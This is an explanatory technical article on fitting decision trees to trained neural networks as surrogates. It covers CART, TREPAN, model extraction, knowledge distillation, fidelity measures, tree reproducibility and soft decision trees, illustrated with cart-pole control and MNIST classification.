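# Decision trees as surrogate explanations of deep networks in image classification and reinforcement learning control

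## Decision trees, deep networks and surrogate models

A decision tree computes its output through a sequence of if-then tests on its input. A deep neural network computes its output through layers of weighted sums, often with millions of weights, and nobody can follow the calculation by reading the weights. A surrogate decision tree is a tree fitted to a trained network to give the same outputs, or nearly the same. Researchers have built such trees since the 1990s, first for small classifiers and later for networks that recognise images or control machines. Surrogate trees are useful because a person can trace a path through a tree and a proof tool can check each path.

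### The parts of a tree

In a decision tree, each internal node holds a test, each branch stands for one answer to the test, and each leaf holds an output. An input enters at the root node and follows the branch that matches the result of each test until it reaches a leaf, and the tree returns that leaf's output. The tree's depth is the largest number of tests on any path from root to leaf. A tree with two branches per test and depth d has at most 2^d leaves and 2^d − 1 internal nodes, so depth 4 allows up to 15 tests and depth 15 allows up to 32,767.

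Trees differ in the tests they use. An axis-aligned split compares one input variable with a threshold, as in "is the angle below 0?", while an oblique split compares a weighted sum of several variables with a threshold. Axis-aligned splits divide the input space into boxes, while oblique splits can divide it at any angle. Marton (2026) explains in *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* that an oblique tree can often capture a relation between variables with fewer nodes, but its tests are harder to read. A compromise is to limit how many variables a test may combine, and *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) defines a family of trees by that limit.

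Trees also differ in their leaves. A constant leaf gives the same output for every input that reaches it, so the output of a tree with constant leaves changes in steps. A linear leaf computes a weighted sum of the input variables, so its output varies smoothly inside the box. Constant leaves are enough for a classifier, but a tree needs many of them to approximate a controller whose force or steering angle varies smoothly with the input.

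### Networks as classifiers and as controllers

A classifier assigns each input to one of a fixed set of classes. In the CIFAR-10 collection, for example, each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in total, and the classes are ten kinds of object. A network turns those numbers into a class layer by layer. Each unit in a layer takes a weighted sum of the previous layer's values, adds a constant and applies a fixed function to the result. In a ReLU ("rectified linear unit") network, that function is max(0, z), which replaces negative sums with zero and leaves positive sums unchanged. The last layer produces one score per class, called a logit, and the network picks the class with the highest score. Training adjusts the weights by gradient descent, taking many small steps, each in the direction that reduces the error.

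A ReLU unit outputs either zero or its input unchanged. A ReLU network therefore divides the input space into regions with flat boundaries, and within each region the same units are active and the network is a single linear function of its input. So a decision tree with oblique splits and linear leaves can copy the network exactly, at least in principle.

The standard toy problem for controllers is balancing a pole on a cart. The *Cart Pole* page of Gymnasium, a software library of test problems, traces it to Barto, Sutton and Anderson. The pole is attached by a free joint to a cart on a frictionless track. At every step, the controller reads four numbers (the cart's position and velocity, and the pole's angle and angular velocity) and pushes the cart left or right. Gymnasium gives a reward of +1 for each step. The episode ends when the pole leans more than 12 degrees, the cart runs off the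 edge of the display, or 500 steps have passed.

A policy is a rule that maps each state of such a system to an action. The return is the total reward the policy collects in one episode, which here is the number of steps, at most 500. Reinforcement learning adjusts a policy to raise its return, without labels for the correct push in each state. A policy with two actions has the form of a classifier that takes states as input and outputs pushes, so the same tree-growing methods work on it. But a policy's outputs, unlike a classifier's, determine its next inputs, so one bad push leads to a state that a good policy might never reach.

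How bad a push is can be put in numbers. The Q-function gives the expected return from taking a particular action in a given state and following the policy afterwards. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, write it for step t of an episode as

Q_t(s, a) = R(s) + Σ P(s, a, s′) · V_{t+1}(s′)

Here R(s) is the reward in state s, P(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a leads from s to s′, V_{t+1}(s′) is the policy's expected return from s′ onwards, and the sum runs over all possible next states. Suppose 300 steps remain and the pole stands almost upright. A competent policy recovers from either push, so Q is about 300 for both. If the pole instead leans 11 degrees to the right and is still falling, a push to the right may save it, while a push to the left ends the episode within a few steps. Q might then be 300 for the right push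 and 3 for the left. A copy of the policy therefore loses far more return from a mistake in the falling state than from one in the upright state, and VIPER, the algorithm of Bastani and colleagues, uses this difference.

### How CART chooses a split

Most surrogate trees come from CART (Classification and Regression Trees), which Leo Breiman and colleagues published in 1984. CART puts all the labelled points at the root, tries every axis-aligned split, keeps the best one, and repeats this on each side of the split. It stops when the points in a node share one label or the tree reaches a size limit.

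The best split leaves the purest groups. The usual measure is Gini impurity, 1 − Σ p², where p is the share of each class in the node. It is 0 when a node contains a single class and 0.5 when two classes mix evenly. The score of a split is the average impurity of its two groups, weighted by the number of points in each.

Take a very small ReLU network as the policy to copy. It reads only the pole's angle θ (in degrees, positive to the right) and its angular velocity ω (in degrees per second). One unit computes max(0, θ + ω) as the score for pushing right, and the other computes max(0, −θ − ω) as the score for pushing left. Here are ten invented states with the network's outputs:

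| Angle θ | Angular velocity ω | Push |
|---|---|---|
| −6 | 3 | left |
| −5 | 8 | right |
| −4 | 1 | left |
| −2 | −3 | left |
| −1 | −1 | left |
| 1 | 2 | right |
| 2 | 4 | right |
| 4 | −2 | right |
| 5 | −8 | left |
| 6 | −4 | right |

Five labels are "left" and five are "right", so the root has impurity 1 − 0.5² − 0.5² = 0.5. Each variable has ten distinct values and therefore nine possible thresholds, which gives eighteen candidate tests. The test θ < 0 puts four lefts and one right on one side, with impurity 1 − 0.8² − 0.2² = 0.32. The other side has one left and four rights, so its impurity and the weighted average are also 0.32. The best test on velocity, ω < 3.5, puts five lefts and three rights on one side (impurity 0.469) and two rights on the other (impurity 0). Its weighted average is 0.8 × 0.469 = 0.375. CART therefore puts θ < 0 at the root. One more test in each half, ω >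 5.5 where θ < 0 and ω < −6 where θ ≥ 0, separates the two exceptions. The tree has three tests, four leaves and depth 2, and it matches the network on all ten states.

The tree is still a different function from the network. At θ = −2 and ω = 4, the network pushes right because θ + ω is positive, but the tree pushes left. A single oblique test, θ + ω < 0, would have reproduced the network everywhere.

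Oblique splits are harder to find, though. For n points and m variables, Laack (2025), in *CART-ELC*, limits the number of candidate oblique splits to at most 2^m times the number of ways to choose m points out of n. With the four cart-pole variables and 1,000 states, this limit is about 660 billion, compared with at most 3,996 axis-aligned splits. Laack's algorithm searches exhaustively through a restricted set of splits that each combine at most r variables, but setting r to three or more still required too much computation in most cases.

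CART is also greedy, meaning that it chooses each split without accounting for later ones. Marton illustrates this drawback with 20 made-up Titanic passengers. CART splits first on age, which lowers the impurity by 0.080, and produces a tree that classifies 85% of the passengers correctly. Splitting first on fare barely lowers the impurity but can lead to a more accurate tree. So when a surrogate matches its network badly, the greedy search may be the cause, and a better tree of the same size may exist.

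### From querying a network to distillation

Each split in a decision tree divides the training examples, so a tree learned from a fixed set has only a handful left for choosing the tests near the bottom. Craven and Shavlik (1996), in *Extracting Tree-Structured Representations of Trained Networks*, recognized that a trained network removes this limit because it can label any input. At each node, their algorithm, TREPAN, generates new inputs that satisfy all the tests on the path to that node, and uses the network as an oracle to label them. It draws each variable at random from its distribution in the training data. In their experiments, TREPAN considered at least 1,000 inputs before choosing each split.

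TREPAN also grows the tree in an unusual order, always expanding the node with the highest value of reach × (1 − fidelity). Reach is the share of inputs that arrive at the node, and fidelity is the share of those on which the tree and network agree. The tree therefore grows where it disagrees with the network most often. Each internal node tests whether at least m of n conditions hold, and the tree was capped at 15 internal nodes to keep it readable.

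Craven and Shavlik tried TREPAN on four problems and compared it with C4.5, a greedy tree learner similar to CART that learned from the original labels:

| Problem | Network accuracy | C4.5 accuracy | TREPAN accuracy | TREPAN fidelity | Internal nodes, C4.5 / TREPAN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heart disease | 84.5% | 71.0% | 81.8% | 94.1% | 17.5 / 11.8 |
| DNA promoters | 90.6% | 84.4% | 87.6% | 85.7% | 11.2 / 9.2 |
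| Protein-coding DNA | 94.1% | 90.3% | 91.4% | 92.4% | 155.0 / 10.0 |
| Congressional votes | 92.2% | 89.2% | 90.8% | 95.9% | 20.1 / 11.2 |

The extracted trees were smaller than the C4.5 trees and more accurate on every problem, although the gain on promoters was not statistically significant. On promoters, the extracted tree disagreed with the network on 14.3% of the examples but misclassified only 12.4%, so in some cases the tree was right and the network wrong. A tree can therefore do well on accuracy and worse on fidelity to the network, or the reverse.

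These networks were tiny by later standards, with one hidden layer of at most 40 units and no more than 64 input variables. Sampling each variable separately suits a table of medical measurements, but doing the same with pixels produces noise. Li, Song and colleagues (2022) surveyed three decades of attempts to combine trees and networks. They concluded that ordinary trees could no longer do for deep networks what TREPAN did for shallow ones, because a single tree is not expressive enough.

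Also in 1996, Leo Breiman and Nong Shang described "born again trees", single trees trained to imitate an ensemble, which is a collection of trees that vote. *Born-Again Tree Ensembles* (2020) addressed the problem of finding the smallest single tree that reproduces a given ensemble exactly.

Later work kept the idea of copying a model but no longer used a tree as the copy. Bucila, Caruana and Niculescu-Mizil (2006) introduced model compression, which copies large ensembles into smaller, faster models for devices such as hearing aids. In *Do Deep Nets Really Need to be Deep?*, Ba and Caruana describe the method as passing unlabelled data through the large model (the teacher), recording its scores, and training the small model (the student) on those scores. In their experiment on speech sounds, a network with a single hidden layer had an error rate of 23.1% when trained on the original labels.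 A network with about as many parameters had an error rate of 21.6% when trained on a teacher's scores, slightly lower than the 21.9% of a deep network of similar size. The shallow network could therefore represent the better function, but training on the labels had failed to find it.

Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, gave the procedure the name that stuck. Their student learns from the teacher's probabilities for every class, the "soft targets", because even the small ones carry information: a picture of a car is more likely to pass for a truck than for a carrot. To bring the small probabilities out, they divide the logits by a number T, the temperature, before converting them:

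q_i = exp(z_i / T) / Σ exp(z_j / T)

Logits of 10, 5 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.993, 0.007 and 0.00005 at T = 1. At T = 5 they give 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, so the student can also learn from the second and third classes. On the MNIST handwritten digits, a large network made 67 test errors and a smaller one trained only on the labels made 146. The smaller network made 74 errors when it was also trained to match the large network's soft targets at T = 20.

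The term "distillation" now covers any training of a student model on a teacher's outputs instead of the original labels or rewards, at any softmax temperature. If the student is a CART classification tree, it uses only the class the teacher chooses, whereas a regression tree can fit the teacher's scores. Soft decision trees, which give a probability of going left or right at each test, can learn from soft targets by gradient descent.

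### Three uses, three kinds of agreement

People build surrogate trees to explain a network, to replace it, or to prove something. A tree that is good enough for one of these purposes can be useless for another.

When a tree is used to explain a network, as in TREPAN, the network stays in use and the tree describes its behaviour. The tree must therefore match the network's outputs, including its mistakes, on the kinds of inputs the network receives in use. It must also be small enough to read, but a smaller tree usually matches the network less closely.

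When a tree replaces the network, it is judged by its own accuracy or return. Disagreement with the network does no harm if the tree still performs the task well, and the network serves mainly as a source of good training data. *Interpretable reinforcement learning with decision-tree pruning* (2026) converts neural policies into trees and then prunes them to make them easier to read. Such pruning can deliberately give up some agreement with the network, which makes sense if the tree will run in its place.

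The third purpose is formal verification. Marzari, Bartocci and Marchesini (2026), in *A Survey on the Verification of Reinforcement Learning Policies*, describe the lack of rigorous guarantees for neural policies as a major barrier to their use in safety-critical settings. Trees are easier to reason about. Bastani and colleagues distilled cart-pole and Pong policies into trees and found verification orders of magnitude more scalable than methods that work on networks. Tree size matters less for verification than for human readers, because a program can check a tree that is too large for anyone to read from end to end. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation* (2026) uses trees with about 1,800 internal nodes at depth 15, each grown from 100,000 recorded states and actions.

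A proof about a decision tree applies directly when the tree controls the machine, whether or not the tree agrees with the network. If the network stays in control, high average agreement is not enough, because the proof covers every state in some region and the network may fail in the states where the two differ. In the ten-state example, the tree matched the network on all of its data but still pushed the wrong way at θ = −2, ω = 4. Extending a proof to the network requires either showing that the tree and network agree on the entire region, or bounding the difference between their outputs and proving the property with that margin included.

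## Fidelity: how agreement with the network is measured

Fidelity is the agreement between a surrogate and its teacher on a stated set of inputs. For a classifier, or a policy that chooses among a few actions, it is usually the share of inputs on which the two outputs match:

fidelity = (1/n) Σ 1[T(x_i) = f(x_i)]

Here T is the tree, f is the network, x_1 to x_n are the test inputs, and 1[…] equals 1 when the outputs match and 0 when they differ. The test inputs should be new to the tree, because a large tree can memorise its training inputs. *Formal Verification of Learned Multi-Agent Communication Policies via Decision Tree Distillation*, for example, measures fidelity on 20,000 held-out state-action pairs. Comparing outputs this way is common. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of how researchers evaluate explanations, lists 34 publications that do it.

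Exact matches are rare when the output is a continuous quantity such as a steering angle, so fidelity is usually measured by the mean squared error, MSE = (1/n) Σ (T(x_i) − f(x_i))², or the coefficient of determination, R² = 1 − MSE / Var(f), where Var(f) is the variance of the network's outputs. An R² of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means that the tree does no better than always predicting the network's average output. Suppose a tree's steering angle has an MSE of 4, so that it is typically 2 degrees off. R² is then 0.96 if the network's angles have a standard deviation of 10 degrees, but only 0.56 if their standard deviation is 3 degrees.

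Some papers on image classifiers use "fidelity" differently, to mean whether a heat map marks the pixels that determined a prediction. *A comprehensive study on fidelity metrics for XAI* (Miró-Nicolau, Jaume-i-Capó and Moyà-Alcover, 2024) tested four measures of this property on decision trees, where the correct explanation is available, and even the best was off by 30%. This result does not concern the agreement between a tree and a network.

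### Fidelity, accuracy and return

For a classifier, the tree's accuracy on the true labels can differ from the network's by at most the share of inputs on which the two disagree. If the network is right on 90% of inputs and fidelity is 95%, the two disagree on 5%, so the tree is right on between 85% and 95%.

The link between fidelity and accuracy is looser for continuous outputs. In *Faithful to What?*, Eshbaugh (2025) trained a network to predict medical insurance costs, then fitted a linear formula to the network's predictions. The formula had an R² of 0.92 with the network but only 0.67 with the real costs, compared with 0.87 for the network. It matched the network closely but predicted the real costs less well than a linear formula fitted directly to them, which reached 0.78. In a second experiment, on house prices, fidelity was about 0.65 both for middle-income districts and for the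 richest tenth, but the surrogate's errors were larger than the network's in the middle-income districts and smaller in the richest. Eshbaugh's surrogates were linear formulas, but the argument does not depend on their being linear.

A policy's actions have no true labels, so return replaces accuracy as the measure of performance. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning via Physics-Aware Policy Distillation* (2026) measures fidelity by the MSE and R² between the tree's torques and the network's. It reports performance separately, as the average return and the share of episodes in which the tree maintains balance for 1,000 steps.

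### Networks that mostly give one answer

Suppose a network that screens X-rays classifies 95% of its inputs as healthy. A tree with a single leaf that labels every input healthy has a fidelity of 95%, although it contains no tests and explains nothing. A fidelity of 96% would therefore be a poor result for a surrogate of this network.

Controllers, too, often choose one action far more than any other. *Interpretable Policy Distillation for Power Grid Topology Control* (Dmitruka and Freivalds, 2026) distilled a controller for a simulated power grid, with 219 possible switching actions, into a tree with 100 leaves. One leaf covers 89.6% of the samples and gives the same action for all of them.

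One remedy is to compute fidelity separately for each class, which *Unifying VXAI* notes for unbalanced data. The single-leaf tree then scores 100% on "healthy" and 0% on everything else. Burger (2026), in *Target-Model Skill in Explainable AI*, instead compares the surrogate with a simple reference predictor r:

skill = 1 − D(T, f) / D(r, f)

D is the mean squared difference between two models' outputs. When the outputs are all 0 or 1, D is the share of inputs on which the models differ. With "always healthy" as the reference, D(r, f) is 0.05, so the single-leaf tree has a skill of 0, a tree with 96% fidelity has 0.2 and a tree with 99% fidelity has 0.8. R² is the skill when the reference is the network's average output, so it already includes this correction. A plain percentage of matching outputs doesn't include it, so readers also need to know how often the network gives its most common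 answer.

### Fidelity depends on the inputs

The three-test tree from the previous section matched its small cart-pole network on all ten invented states. If the angle and the angular velocity are spread evenly from −10 to 10, the tree and the network agree on 87% of states. If both are spread evenly from −3 to 3, with the pole nearly upright, they agree on only 75%, because in that range the tree's output depends on the angle alone. The 75% figure matters most if a good controller keeps the pole nearly upright.

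Burger measured the same effect with a network that separates two interlocking crescents of points. He chose 50 places where the network scored the two classes almost equally, fitted a simple surrogate around each one and tested it on 4,500 random points nearby. The mean squared disagreement between surrogate and network was 0.054 over all the test points but 0.109 close to the chosen place, where skill fell from 0.74 to 0.26. Only 4.3% of the test points lay that close, so the poor fit there barely affected the average.

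The inputs for fitting a tree raise the same question. TREPAN drew each variable separately, which produces combinations that never occur together. Bastani, Kim and Bastani (2017), in *Interpreting Blackbox Models via Model Extraction*, first fit a mixture of Gaussian distributions to the training inputs. A mixture is a weighted sum of several bell-shaped clouds, so it can capture some of the relations between variables. Their algorithm then grows the tree from the root:

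1. It collects the tests on the path to a leaf. With axis-aligned splits, these reduce to a lower and an upper limit for each variable, so the leaf is a box.
2. It reweights each cloud by the probability that a point from that cloud falls inside the box.
3. It picks a cloud according to the new weights and draws each variable from that cloud's bell curve, cut off at the limits of the box.
4. It labels the new points with the network and finds the split that lowers Gini impurity most.
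5. It splits the leaf with the largest gain, and repeats until the tree reaches its size limit.

Every sampled point falls in the right box, however small. The "born again" method of Breiman and Shang samples from the whole input space and discards points outside the box, so it runs short of data deep in the tree. Bastani and colleagues found that their method had higher fidelity than CART on all twelve problems they compared, although some gains were small. On mountain car, where a weak engine must get a car out of a valley, agreement was 81.3%, compared with 78.6% for CART. On a pendulum with continuous actions, the mean squared error was 0.56, compared with 1.66 for CART.

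They also proved that the extracted tree converges to T*, the tree that the same greedy procedure would build from unlimited data. For any ε and δ above zero, given enough samples, the extracted tree agrees with T* on at least a share 1 − ε of inputs, with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof assumes that the input distribution is continuous and bounded and that no two splits tie for best.

The theorem guarantees agreement with T*, but T* may approximate the network poorly. If the network pushes right when θ + ω is positive, its decision boundary is a diagonal line, which a greedy axis-aligned tree of fixed size can only approximate with a coarse staircase, however many samples it is trained on. The theorem also gives no value for n, and its percentages apply to inputs drawn from the fitted mixture.

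A distribution fitted to data can produce impossible inputs. Burger generated census records by adding Gaussian noise to real ones, and 73% of the generated records broke a physical constraint, mostly through negative capital gains or losses. Preserving the correlations between variables did not help, but drawing from nearby real records removed the violations.

### From single states to whole episodes

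A policy acts many times in a row. Suppose a tree and a network agree in 97.9% of states, and disagreements are independent from step to step. A 200-step episode then contains 200 × 0.021 = 4.2 disagreements on average, and only about 1.4% of episodes (0.979^200) contain none. Fidelity would have to be about 99.65% for half of episodes to contain none.

In practice, successive states resemble each other, so disagreements tend to come in runs rather than occur independently, and more than 1.4% of episodes may have none. But a disagreement can also move the system into states that the network never visited during data collection, where the tree may agree with the network much less often.

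*From Black Box to Executable Logic* (2026) gives a worst-case limit on the damage. The paper distils policies into lists of rules, but the theorem holds for any deterministic student. It uses a discount factor γ, slightly below 1, which makes a reward k steps ahead count γ^k times as much as an immediate one. If the student disagrees with the teacher on a share ε of the states the teacher visits, it loses at most

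2 · R_max · ε / (1 − γ)²

of the return, where R_max is the largest possible reward per step. One factor of 1/(1 − γ) reflects the length of the episode, and the other reflects the fact that a single wrong action can cost all the reward that would have followed. With R_max = 1 and γ = 0.99, no policy can earn more than 100. At ε = 0.021 the limit on the loss is 420, so it guarantees nothing. Guaranteeing a loss of at most 10 would take 99.95% agreement.

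Measured returns show that a tree's fidelity is only loosely related to its return. *Interpretability via Model Extraction* (2017), by Bastani, Kim and Bastani, describes their sampling method and compares two 31-node trees extracted from one cart-pole controller. The table lists these trees with the power-grid surrogates of Dmitruka and Freivalds, who also fitted a random forest of 100 trees.

| Task | Surrogate | Agreement with teacher | Surrogate's return | Teacher's return |
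|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | Tree with new samples at each node | 86.8% | 190.0 | 200.0 |
| Cart-pole | CART tree | 83.8% | 35.6 | 200.0 |
| Power grid | Tree with 100 leaves | 78.3% | 5,584 | 4,530 |
| Power grid | Random forest | 63.3% | 5,581 | 4,530 |

On cart-pole, a difference of three percentage points in agreement accompanied a fivefold difference in return. On the power grid, the forest agreed with the teacher far less often than the tree did but achieved the same return. Both surrogates outperformed the teacher. Dmitruka and Freivalds suggest that this is partly because the teacher was only partly trained and sampled its actions from a distribution, whereas the surrogates always give the same action in the same state. They measured agreement only in stressed states, in which at least one power line carried more than 85% of its limit.

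Dahlin, Kalagarla and colleagues (2020), in *Designing Interpretable Approximations to Deep Reinforcement Learning with Soft Decision Trees*, studied the relation between agreement and return more systematically. Their main teacher was a network with 1,419 parameters that had learned mountain car by estimating the Q-function. They recorded 167,085 of its decisions, with equal numbers of each of the three actions, and fitted ordinary ("hard") and soft trees of depths 2 to 9. For each tree, they measured how often its action matched the network's on a grid of 100 positions by 100 velocities. They also started the tree and the network from 400 states and computed the root-mean-square difference between their returns, divided by the largest return in absolute value.

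About 80% agreement on the grid was enough for a return comparable to the network's. The share of matching actions predicted a tree's average return better than the difference in returns from the 400 states did. Soft trees agreed best with the network at depth 5, while hard trees kept improving up to depth 9. The depth-5 soft tree, with 190 parameters, had a slightly lower average return than the network, but the confidence intervals overlapped. Hard trees matched the network from depth 7 onwards, with at least 330 parameters.

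So 80% agreement can be enough, even though 97.9% agreement would leave almost every 200-step episode with some disagreement. One reason is that the grid counts every state equally, including states that a working controller never reaches. In Dahlin and colleagues' cart-pole experiment, agreement and return had no clear relation for soft trees. They point out that episodes start with the pole close to upright, so many of the tested states may hardly ever occur. The other reason is that many disagreements do little harm, such as a wrong push when the pole is almost upright, which is why VIPER weights each error by how much it reduces the return.

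The 80% figure therefore applies only to one task, one grid and one teacher. It is not a general threshold, because the CART tree reached 83.8% agreement but had a return of just 35.6.

### Fitting the tree again

Two trees can have the same fidelity but use different tests. If two candidate splits lower impurity by almost the same amount, chance differences in the sample determine which one CART picks, and that choice changes the tests further down. In *Approximation Trees*, Zhou, Zhou and Hooker (2018) fitted 100 trees to a random forest that diagnoses depression from an 88-item questionnaire. They fitted each tree to a fresh set of generated answers nine times the size of the training set, and all 100 trees were different. Someone who read only one of these trees could mistake the effects of sampling for a property of the forest.

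Their remedy is to keep generating inputs at each node until the choice of split is repeatable. After drawing n inputs and labelling them with the teacher, the algorithm compares the best split with each rival. Let Δ be the gap between their impurity scores and σ a measure of how much a single input contributes to the uncertainty in that gap. The probability that a fresh sample of the same size would reverse the order is about

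p = P(Z > Δ√n / (σ√2))

where Z follows the standard normal distribution. The √2 appears because both the old sample and the new one vary. The algorithm adds up p over all rivals and accepts the split if the sum is below a limit α. Otherwise it draws more inputs, up to a cap. For a single rival, the number it needs is

n > 2 z² σ² / Δ²

where z is the normal quantile for α, or 1.28 for α = 0.1. Halving the gap quadruples the number of inputs. If σ is 0.5, a gap of 0.01 takes about 8,200 inputs and a gap of 0.001 takes about 820,000.

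A surrogate tree can have high fidelity even when the sample used to build it was too small to settle its structure. With α = 0.1 and at most 500,000 inputs per node, 100 attempts on the depression forest gave only six different trees, and 86 of the 100 were identical. Agreement with the forest stayed at about the same level, above 80%. The method worked less well on a red-wine data set, where 100 attempts gave 26 different trees and the most common appeared 18 times. In a simulation with five variables, all 100 trees were the same only when the cap was raised to a million inputs per node, although fidelity was nearly as high with a cap of 10,000.

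The sampling method of Bastani and colleagues also makes trees more repeatable, but it has no test for when to stop. They extracted ten trees from a forest that predicts diabetes risk and compared every pair. With 2,000 samples per node, 52% of corresponding nodes had the same test, and with 20,000 samples 67% did. The figures for the "born again" method were 22% and 25%.

Zhou, Xu and Hooker (2022), in *A Generic Approach for Reproducible Model Distillation*, replaced the test on single splits with a test on whole models. Their algorithm generates many candidate trees, ranks them by average disagreement with the teacher, and enlarges the sample until the top-ranked tree would probably rank first again. On breast cancer data with trees of depth 3, the most common structure appeared in 11 of 100 attempts without the test, 94 with it, and 14 with the older split-by-split test. Both tests were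 capped at 100,000 inputs, a fifth of the cap in the 2018 experiments. At depth 7 the new test gave no visible benefit on these data, because too many different trees fitted the teacher almost equally well.

Neither test measures how the tree varies when the network is retrained. A network retrained on new data may lead to a different tree, no matter how many inputs the algorithm generates.

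## Soft decision trees distilled from networks

CART picks its tests one at a time and never revises them. Frosst and Hinton (2017), in *Distilling a Neural Network Into a Soft Decision Tree*, instead fixed the size of the tree in advance and trained all its tests together by gradient descent. Gradient descent can't train an ordinary tree this way, because a tiny change to a threshold usually leaves every output unchanged, which makes the gradient zero. They therefore replaced the yes-or-no answer at each node with a probability that changes smoothly with the node's weights.

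### How a soft tree computes its output

Each internal node i has one weight per input variable, written together as w_i, and a constant b_i. Frosst and Hinton call the weights a filter. For an input x, the probability of taking the right-hand branch is

p_i(x) = σ(β(x · w_i + b_i)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here x · w_i is a weighted sum of all the input variables, so every test is oblique. The sigmoid function σ turns any number z into a value between 0 and 1. It gives 0.5 at z = 0, 0.88 at z = 2 and 0.12 at z = −2. A larger β makes the test sharper by pushing the probabilities towards 0 or 1.

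The probability of reaching leaf ℓ, written P^ℓ(x), is the product of the branch probabilities along its path. Every input reaches every leaf with some probability, and these probabilities add up to 1. Each leaf stores a distribution over the classes, in which class k has probability Q_k^ℓ. Frosst and Hinton call a leaf a "bigot" because this distribution is the same for every input. Training adjusts one logit per class at each leaf, and a softmax at temperature 1 converts these logits into probabilities.

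In the state θ = −2, ω = 4, the small cart-pole network pushes right but the three-test CART tree pushes left. The example below applies a soft tree of depth 2, with invented weights and β = 1, to this state. The right-hand branch is labeled "yes" and the left-hand branch "no", to avoid confusing branches with pushes.

| Node | Weighted sum | Value at θ = −2, ω = 4 | Probability of "yes" |
|---|---|---|---|
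| Root | 0.5θ + 0.4ω | 0.6 | 0.646 |
| After "no" | 0.2θ + 0.3ω − 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.599 |
| After "yes" | 0.3θ + 0.5ω − 0.4 | 1.0 | 0.731 |

Multiplying along each path gives the probabilities of the four leaves:

| Path | Path probability | Stored probability of pushing right |
|---|---|---|
| no, no | 0.354 × 0.401 = 0.142 | 0.05 |
| no, yes | 0.354 × 0.599 = 0.212 | 0.40 |
| yes, no | 0.646 × 0.269 = 0.174 | 0.60 |
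| yes, yes | 0.646 × 0.731 = 0.472 | 0.95 |

Averaging the predictions of this tree's leaves, weighted by path probability, gives a 64% probability of pushing right, while using only the most probable leaf gives 95%. Frosst and Hinton found averaging marginally more accurate on test data, but they used the single leaf because its explanation consists of the tests on one path rather than every test in the tree.

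### Training on the teacher's outputs

The training loss compares each leaf's distribution with a target distribution T and weights the result by the path probability:

L(x) = −Σ_ℓ P^ℓ(x) Σ_k T_k log Q_k^ℓ

The inner sum, with its minus sign, is the cross-entropy between the target and leaf distributions, which is lowest when the two are equal. The equation printed in the paper also takes the logarithm of the whole sum, which is a negative number, so the version here follows the paper's description in words.

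Suppose the teacher gives a probability of 0.8 to pushing right. The cross-entropies of the four leaves, in table order, are 2.41, 0.84, 0.59 and 0.64, and the loss is 0.92. The loss would be 0.50, the lowest possible, if every leaf stored 0.8. The first leaf contributes more than a third of the loss, although the state has only a 14% chance of reaching it. Gradient descent can change what that leaf stores, or change the tests to send such states elsewhere. At the root, the "no" side has an average cross-entropy of 1.47 and the "yes" side 0.63, so the update makes "yes" more probable for this state. The same step also adjusts the other two tests and all four leaves.

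Training can get stuck if a test sends almost everything one way. The slope of the sigmoid is p(1 − p), which is 0.25 at p = 0.5 but only about 0.001 at p = 0.999, so a lopsided test hardly changes any more and one side of the tree goes unused. To prevent this, Frosst and Hinton measure the average share of inputs that take the right-hand branch at node i,

α_i = Σ_x P^i(x) p_i(x) / Σ_x P^i(x)

where P^i(x) is the probability of reaching the node, and add a penalty to the loss:

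C = −λ Σ_i [0.5 log α_i + 0.5 log(1 − α_i)]

A node that splits its inputs evenly adds 0.69λ, and a node that sends 99% of them one way adds 2.31λ. Even splits make less sense near the bottom of the tree, where a node may handle just two classes in unequal numbers. Frosst and Hinton therefore halve the penalty with each level of depth. They also average the estimate of α over more batches at deeper nodes, because few inputs in any one training batch reach those nodes. Together, the two adjustments gave much better test accuracy.

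### Results on digits, board games and letters

An MNIST digit is a 28 by 28 grid of grey pixels, or 784 numbers. The teacher was a network with two convolutional layers, which apply the same small filters at every position in the image, followed by a fully connected layer. The student was a soft tree of depth 8, with 255 tests, 256 leaves and about 203,000 learned numbers. Its training targets combined the true labels with the network's predictions.

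Frosst and Hinton also tested their method on the Connect4 and Letter datasets. In Connect4, the input is a board position and the classes are the possible results of the game. Letter contains measurements of capital letters, and the teacher for it was an ensemble of networks.

| Data set | Tree depth | Tree trained on labels | Distilled tree | Teacher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 8 | 94.45% | 96.76% | 99.21% |
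| Connect4 | 8 | 78.63% | 80.60% | not reported |
| Letter | 9 | 78.0% | 81.0% | 95.9% |

On MNIST, distillation recovered 2.31 of the 4.76 percentage points of accuracy between the tree trained on labels and the network, consistent with the paper's description of "about halfway". The distilled tree misclassified 324 of the 10,000 test images, compared with 555 for the tree trained on labels, but that was still about four times the network's 79. On the Letter dataset, distillation recovered only about a sixth of the gap.

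The paper reports accuracy but not fidelity, though the MNIST accuracies put bounds on fidelity. The tree misclassifies 3.24% of the test images and the network 0.79%. They can disagree only on images that at least one of them gets wrong, which is at most 3.24% + 0.79% = 4.03% of the test set, and they must disagree on at least 3.24% − 0.79% = 2.45%. Fidelity was therefore between about 96.0% and 97.6%.

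Frosst and Hinton attribute the weakness of trees to a shortage of data in the lower nodes. If MNIST's 60,000 training images spread evenly over 256 leaves, each leaf gets about 234 of them. Soft targets give the tree more information per image. Frosst and Hinton meant the tree to replace the network at test time, and they point out that the tree works in a completely different way from the network. The tree's filters explain its own predictions but don't show how the network reaches its predictions.

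### What the filters show

An MNIST filter has one weight per pixel, so it can be viewed as an image. Frosst and Hinton display a whole tree of depth 4 this way. At its rightmost internal node, the only likely classes left are 3 and 8, and the filter responds to ink in the two places where a stroke would close a 3 into an 8. On Connect4, the root filter separates games with pieces at the edges of the board from games with pieces in the centre.

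A full explanation of one prediction by the depth-8 tree consists of eight filters with 6,272 pixel weights in total, and many different images can produce the same weighted sum. A viewer can see roughly what a filter tests for from its picture, but not the exact condition.

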